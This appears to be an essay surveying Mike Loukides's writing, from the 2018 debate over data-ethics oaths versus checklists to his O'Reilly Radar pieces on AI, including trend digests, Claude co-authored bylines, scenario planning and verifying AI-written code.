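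Data scientists were then debating whether their profession needed its own Hippocratic oath. Eubanks (2018), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science*, describes a February 2018 meeting to draft a code of ethics. Patil, who had argued for a code, called the meeting the field's "Constitutional Convention". But in *Ethics and Data Science*, Loukides, Mason and Patil (2018) said the profession already had good principles, including an Association for Computing Machinery code that went back to 1993, and that the hard part was applying them. For example, a code can require informed consent without explaining how to obtain it from millions of people online.

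O'Reilly's *Of oaths and checklists* makes four complaints about oaths. People can take an oath once and then forget it. Its principles are too general to settle much, and for centuries doctors who sincerely meant to do no harm killed patients by not washing their hands. An organisation can also use an oath as cover for bad behaviour. Finally, an oath does little to help people put its principles into practice.

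Loukides and his co-authors preferred checklists, an idea they took from the surgeon Atul Gawande. Every surgeon knows not to leave a sponge inside a patient, but under pressure some forget. A checklist makes them stop and look during every operation. The British government had already produced a data ethics workbook, but it required written answers to 46 questions, and they thought that much paperwork would make developers stop thinking about ethics altogether.

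Their own list has 13 questions:

- Three concern consent: what kind the team needs, how it will collect it, and whether users have had a clear explanation.
- Five concern fairness. The team should test its training data, look for sources of bias, compare results and error rates between groups of users, and keep checking as the software's behaviour drifts over time.
- Four concern things going wrong. They cover possible attacks and abuse, the security of users' data, redress for people harmed, and whether the team can shut the software down.
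- The last asks whether the team itself has a diversity of backgrounds and opinions.

Developers were to read the list at the start of a project and work through it before every release. The authors conceded that a team could do a poor job and still tick the box, but it would at least have gone on record. A team could also find that its system wrongly rejects one group of loan applicants twice as often as another, and still truthfully tick the box for having tested its error rates.

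The "five Cs" are broader guidelines for dealing with users. In O'Reilly's *The five Cs*, the authors begin with a golden rule, that people should treat others' data as they would want others to treat their own, and then break it down:

- **Consent** means that users agree to what a company collects and how it will use it. Most agreements offer only a choice between accepting everything and going without the service.
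- **Clarity** means that users understand what they are agreeing to. People who played a Cambridge Analytica quiz on Facebook knew they were answering questions, but may not have known that they were also exposing their friends' data.
- **Consistency** means keeping promises over time, including the promise to keep data safe.
- **Control** lets people see what a company holds about them, change it or have it deleted.
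- **Consequences** are the harms a team should try to foresee. The fitness company Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes to help people find places to run, and revealed the locations of American military bases and patrol routes in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In 2011, Loukides had welcomed covert products and written that their data had to be collected invisibly. Some of those products would be difficult to reconcile with consent and clarity. He and his co-authors now wanted designers to see explaining data collection as part of their job.

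In *Data's day of reckoning*, Patil, Mason and Loukides (2018) also wanted employers to let any member of a data team halt a product, as Toyota's factory workers could stop the production line by pulling a cord. The product would stay offline until the team had dealt with the problem. They argued that employees whose objections got nowhere should be able to take them higher without fear of retaliation, through a channel like the one American diplomats can use to send dissenting views to the Secretary of State. They also wanted companies to publish specific principles and review each product's likely effects on people.

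They suggested giving candidates a problem in job interviews. The candidate has a large set of demographic data and may not use race, but discovers that other variables together act as a proxy for it. A good discussion would cover what the system is for, since using the proxy to decide who gets a service is different from using it to check whether the company is obeying the law.

Others soon imitated the checklist. Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* (2018) quotes one group, who said theirs was "heavily inspired" by the July essay. The group attached real examples to each item and told teams to delete questions that didn't apply.

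Critics of this general approach doubted that forgetfulness was the main problem. Simply Statistics' *I'm a data scientist* (2015) had warned that checklists alone wouldn't fix data analysis, because many of the people using them would have no formal training. Gawande's surgeons already know how to count sponges, but a programmer asked whether the training data is "fair and representative" may have no idea how to find out. Patil, Mason and Loukides made much the same complaint about oaths, which they said tell people to be fair without telling them how. HackerNoon's *On the difficulty of creating a data science code of ethics* likewise blamed the field's recent failures on poor design and argued that no code would have prevented them. That argument is stronger against oaths than against a list that makes people run tests, but the tests still require competence. Patil, Mason and Loukides's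 answer was education. They wanted universities to build ethics into ordinary programming assignments and grade students on it, and employers to keep training people afterwards.

A more serious objection is that a checklist doesn't give data scientists the authority to end a harmful practice, which may be how their company makes its money. *Are Ethics Enough in Data Science?*, a course text that draws on the scholar Ben Green, points out that much of this work assumes many harms would disappear if data scientists were more alert to ethics. Loukides and his two co-authors saw at least part of this problem. They wrote that the incentives of companies that own data products hadn't aligned with the good of their users, and that individual responsibility wasn't enough. Their stop cord and protected channel for complaints would give employees some power, but only where managers agreed to introduce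 them. They were more hesitant about outside enforcement. They thought the review boards used in medical research were too slow for software and that lawmakers often lacked technical knowledge, and they said only that "we may need to consider regulation".

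## Writing about AI for O'Reilly Radar, 2019 to 2026

In March 2019, eight months after the ethics book, Loukides and Roger Magoulas published *What is O’Reilly Radar?*, which used the name for O'Reilly's whole method of spotting trends. The online publication is one product of that method. Radar's staff read widely, talk to people in the industry, run surveys and conferences, and analyse how customers use O'Reilly's online learning platform. Then they name the trend. Loukides and Magoulas credited Radar with helping to spread "Web 2.0" and "big data".

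They also listed five themes that business leaders should think about: AI, the changing economy, the future of companies, software architecture and coping with disruption. By 2023, however, most of Loukides's own essays were about AI.

### The monthly digest

The earliest *Radar Trends to Watch* on O'Reilly's list of Loukides's articles is dated 13 September 2019. The list includes an issue for every month from then through August 2026, 84 in all. Loukides (2026) published the December issue on 1 December.

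An issue opens with a paragraph or two of comment, followed by short notes sorted by field. Most notes are a few sentences about something Loukides has read, with a link. Some are purely practical. The April 2026 issue of O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) has one on the "Potato Prompt", a standing instruction that makes a chatbot harshly critical whenever the word "potato" appears. Others are there because he enjoyed them, such as a note the following month that reads, in full, "Doesn't every musician need tools to typeset Gregorian chant?"

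AI took up much less of the digest five years earlier. In the August 2021 issue of *Radar trends to watch*, Loukides (2021) had 38 notes, nine of them under "AI and Data". Those nine included DeepMind's release of its protein-folding software and an attempt to synthesise speech from a paralysed patient's brainwaves. Even counting notes in other sections that touch on machine learning, only about a third of the issue was about AI. His opening comment was about ransomware, and none of the six security notes mentioned AI.

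The May 2026 issue of O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) has 64 notes, and about 50 concern AI. Outside the AI section, these include half the security notes and all five on infrastructure. The opening comment contrasts Anthropic, which had restricted Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to a small group of companies, with OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.5 to everyone, although some people thought it was just as useful to hackers.

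These counts measure what one editor found worth passing on, and he sometimes got tired of AI. "This month, we'll give AI a rest," he wrote in the September 2024 issue of O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2024), although the issue's subtitle still began with AI. Loukides, who had written a book on performance tuning, instead recommended Alex Russell's essays, which blamed bloated JavaScript for making web pages slower while laptops and networks became faster.

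### Claude as co-author

O'Reilly lists Claude, Anthropic's large language model, as Loukides's co-author on the essay "Local AI", published on 1 May 2026, and on the May digest, published four days later. Another Radar writer, Kord Davis, had already shared a byline with Claude on "Show Your Work: The Case for Radical AI Transparency", published on 27 April.

Loukides didn't explain in the May issue what Claude had contributed. The April issue, published under his name alone, also had short introductions to the main sections, so those in the May issue aren't clear evidence of Claude's work. The September issue of *Radar Trends to Watch* (Loukides, 2026) begins "Coauthored with Claude", and then Loukides wonders in the first person whether everyone had been on holiday in August. The page's data, however, lists him as the only author. Bylines therefore don't reliably show which of the other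 2026 issues Claude worked on.

About 15 of the 64 notes in May are about Anthropic or its products, so a reader would want to know whether Anthropic's model helped to choose or word them, even though they aren't advertising. One notes that a new Claude model breaks text into more billable units, which is in effect a price rise. Others cover a decline in the performance of Anthropic's programming tool and the accidental leak of its source code.

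### Reports on platform usage and AI adoption

Loukides also wrote longer reports for the company. O'Reilly's list includes "Technology Trends" for each year from 2022 to 2025, "AI Adoption in the Enterprise" for 2021 and 2022, and "Generative AI in the Enterprise" in November 2023.

Usage data from the learning platform was one of the company's main sources for such work. In 2019 Loukides and Magoulas called the platform a "massive sensor". They saw growing interest in cloud computing and in microservices, the small, separate programs that make up a larger application. They took this as a sign that companies were adopting a new style of software, and said conversations in many industries confirmed it.

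This sensor only detects O'Reilly's customers, who are people or employers willing to pay for technical training. Programmers who already know a tool well have no reason to take a course on it, and those who take the course may never need the tool at work. Interest in a subject might also rise simply because O'Reilly has published something good on it. In the same 2019 article, O'Reilly reported "increasing and considerable" attention to blockchain among organisations on the platform, though Loukides and Magoulas warned that the technology might come to nothing. Neither the August 2021 digest nor the May 2026 one mentions blockchain.

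Surveys have a similar weakness, since people who answer a technical publisher's questions about AI are probably more interested in it than most. By December 2025 Loukides seemed to trust surveys less. He and Tim O'Reilly wrote that surveys of corporate attitudes didn't persuade them and they would rather hear from people who were putting AI systems to work.

### From ChatGPT to "What If?"

In 2016 Loukides and Ben Lorica estimated that general intelligence was more than ten years away. He returned to the question in June 2022 with "Closer to AGI?". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He published "'Sentience' is the Wrong Question" two weeks later. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and six of his 2023 titles contain its name, including "What Are ChatGPT and Its Friends?" in March and "Real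 World Programming with ChatGPT" in April. He discussed the campaign to halt AI development in "Pause AI?" in May.

Loukides also wrote repeatedly about copyright. He published "What Does Copyright Say about Generative Models?" in December 2022. A year later, he and Tim O'Reilly published "Copyright, AI, and Provenance" on Radar, four days after Project Syndicate ran their article on AI and copyright. Provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from, was still a topic in November 2026, when Loukides put it in the subtitle of that month's *Radar Trends to Watch* digest (Loukides, 2026).

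*What If AI in 2026 and Beyond*, the two men's most ambitious essay on AI, appeared on 8 December 2025 and compared two futures. In the first, AI is an "economic singularity": within the decade, systems become good enough to do most of the thinking that people are now paid for, owners of capital take a much larger share of income, and the first companies to master the technology pull far ahead. In the second, which they took from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, AI is a "normal technology". It is important but spreads over decades, even if someone builds AGI, because companies have to integrate it, secure it, train people to use it and satisfy regulators.

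Borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres is rational if the first future is coming. If the second is, much of that money will be lost, like the money telephone companies spent on surplus fibre-optic cable around 1999.

Loukides and Tim O'Reilly declined to predict which it would be. They borrowed from scenario planning, in which people imagine very different futures, watch for early signs of each, and look for strategies that would work in any of them. One sign they considered was AI's success outside programming. They thought programming was close to an ideal subject for AI because it has well-defined problems, formal languages, immediate feedback and a huge amount of training material, so progress there was weak evidence of general intelligence. The "real test" would be in harder fields, further from the expertise of the people building the models.

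Two items in O'Reilly's May 2026 digest bear on this. OpenAI had announced GPT-Rosalind, a model tuned for 50 common workflows in biology, and Claude had outperformed people on some problems in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Neither item settles the question, because announcing a model doesn't show how well it works, and Anthropic had picked alignment problems that were easy to score, as the digest noted. Many questions in medicine and law, two of the fields where the essay suggested AI might fail to generalise, are much harder to score.

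Loukides and Tim O'Reilly were more willing to bet on companies. They argued that OpenAI was building far more capacity than it could pay for, which made sense only if the singularity arrived. Anthropic was selling programming tools to people who would pay for them, and Google could fit AI into products it already had. Both of those strategies could work in either future. They thought the most likely trigger for a crash was that Anthropic and Google would do so well against OpenAI that investors stopped believing it could meet its commitments. The chips would soon be obsolete, but new power stations and grids might remain useful, as railways had after the bubble of the 1840s.

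The last part of the essay has ten "what if" questions, each with a suggested response. For instance, a business that depends on investors to cover 40 per cent of the cost of running its models should end that dependence before the money runs out. One that can do 80 per cent of its AI work on laptop-grade chips has some protection if electricity becomes scarce. To prepare for a major security incident, companies should give agents access only to what they need and keep a person involved in high-stakes decisions.

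Loukides's digests later returned to some of these questions. In May 2026 he noted that Anthropic had agreed to buy 3.5 gigawatts of computing power, and he took the choice of unit to mean that electricity had replaced chips as the limit. The essay had also asked what would happen if AI became a cheap commodity. By September, in the digest he wrote with Claude, he thought the latest frontier models had at best a small advantage over the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both developments would make it harder for one company to dominate. The Mythos story could be evidence of the opposite, since Anthropic had a capability it thought too dangerous to release, but the May digest also reported that small open-weight models could find flaws just as well inside the right system.

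Doug Belshaw summarised the essay on his blog under a line from it, *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*. He took the main point to be that AI would probably fall somewhere between the two futures, transforming some industries quickly and taking decades to reach others. He also took from it that AI's demand for energy was likely to speed up the move to renewables, but Loukides and Tim O'Reilly had said only that the demand might save renewable energy from the Trump administration's hostility. The "somewhere in between" conclusion would be hard to prove wrong, and it is less useful than the riskier bets on particular companies.

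### Checking what AI writes

The day after "What If?", Loukides published *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, a shorter piece on how to tell whether an AI system's work is right. He compared AI with quantum computers, which also make mistakes. Quantum computers suit problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 3,233 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 53 times 61 is correct. If the number is 600 digits long, an ordinary computer can't find the factors in any reasonable time, but it can instantly multiply the ones a quantum computer proposes. If the answer is wrong, the quantum computer tries again.

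People often use AI where no such check exists. The programmer Tim Bray read his own biography on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, and found several big errors and many small ones that nobody else would have noticed. Some of the cited sources didn't support the text at all.

Loukides connected this with a rule proposed by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that ordinary software automates what people can specify and AI automates what they can verify. When a computer can score each attempt, a model can practise a task many times and learn from its successes. This would explain why AI is so uneven. Loukides called Karpathy's emphasis on verification a "huge step forward" but expected verification to be difficult, perhaps more difficult than training the models. He left open whether a system would have to contact Bray before publishing his biography, and whether AI should write biographies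 at all.

In March 2026 Loukides wrote about the problem of checking code in "Beyond Code Review". Programmers usually have a colleague read their changes, a practice called code review. Loukides called it "an expensive way to do something that may not be all that useful", according to a post by the Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet. Corbet sarcastically summarised the alternative as getting the specifications right, meaning the descriptions of what a program should do.

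The replies to Corbet were mostly hostile. Lars Marowsky-Brée said he would accept the idea once AI could reliably turn a natural-language specification into machine code and give the same result every time. Another reader disputed Loukides's claim that machine-generated code is especially hard to understand, and said review is also where the author and the reviewer discover they had different requirements in mind. The day before "Beyond Code Review" came out, Martin Fowler (2026) had agreed with David Poll, in *Fragments*, that people exaggerate how much review is about catching bugs. Poll sees review as a way to decide whether a change should be in the product at all, and Fowler sees it mainly as a way to keep the code healthy.

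Loukides's argument is stronger if the specification is mathematical. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues for this kind of formal specification. Reviewers can't reliably spot a carefully planted flaw, and an attacker can study the tests and design bugs that pass them. A formal specification defines correct behaviour independently of the AI that wrote the code. This partly answers Marowsky-Brée, because if a computer can prove that the code meets the specification, it doesn't matter whether the AI would write the same code twice.

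Someone still has to write the right specification, which can be surprisingly hard. If it requires only that a program take a list of numbers and return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. It must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A proof also can't settle Poll's question about whether the product needs the feature.

Loukides returned to the subject on 12 May in *Burnout and Cognitive Debt*, this time from the programmer's side. He connected two arguments that people had been having separately. Steve Yegge had written that working with AI agents is fast and fun but exhausting, and recommended no more than four or five hours a day. Loukides joked that most developers spend at most a fifth of their time writing code anyway, which would leave them about an hour and a half with their agents. Margaret Storey was worried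 about "cognitive debt", which builds up when the people responsible for a program lose track of how it is put together. The term echoes "technical debt", which programmers have long used for shortcuts in code that someone will have to fix later.

Loukides thought cognitive debt built up much faster when programmers were burned out. A tired programmer is more likely to accept code because it works and passes its tests, without asking how it fits the overall design. Agents produce code so quickly that these decisions pile up, until nobody can safely add a feature or fix a bug. He had done this himself without AI, when he added a feature without thinking enough about the structure and then added some more code. When he needed a third feature, he found that the right pieces were all there but in the wrong places.

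He warned that the debt can grow without limit "if nobody is looking hard at the code", which is slightly at odds with his dismissal of code review two months earlier. The two views are compatible if programmers can keep understanding a system's design without reading every change, but he didn't explain how they would do that when agents are writing most of the code.

He also wrote that agents couldn't yet keep track of how a whole project fits together as it develops over a long period, so people still had to do this. He based this on his own experience and other programmers' essays, without measurements, and acknowledged that agents were improving quickly. A proper test would have to follow a large program through years of changing requirements.
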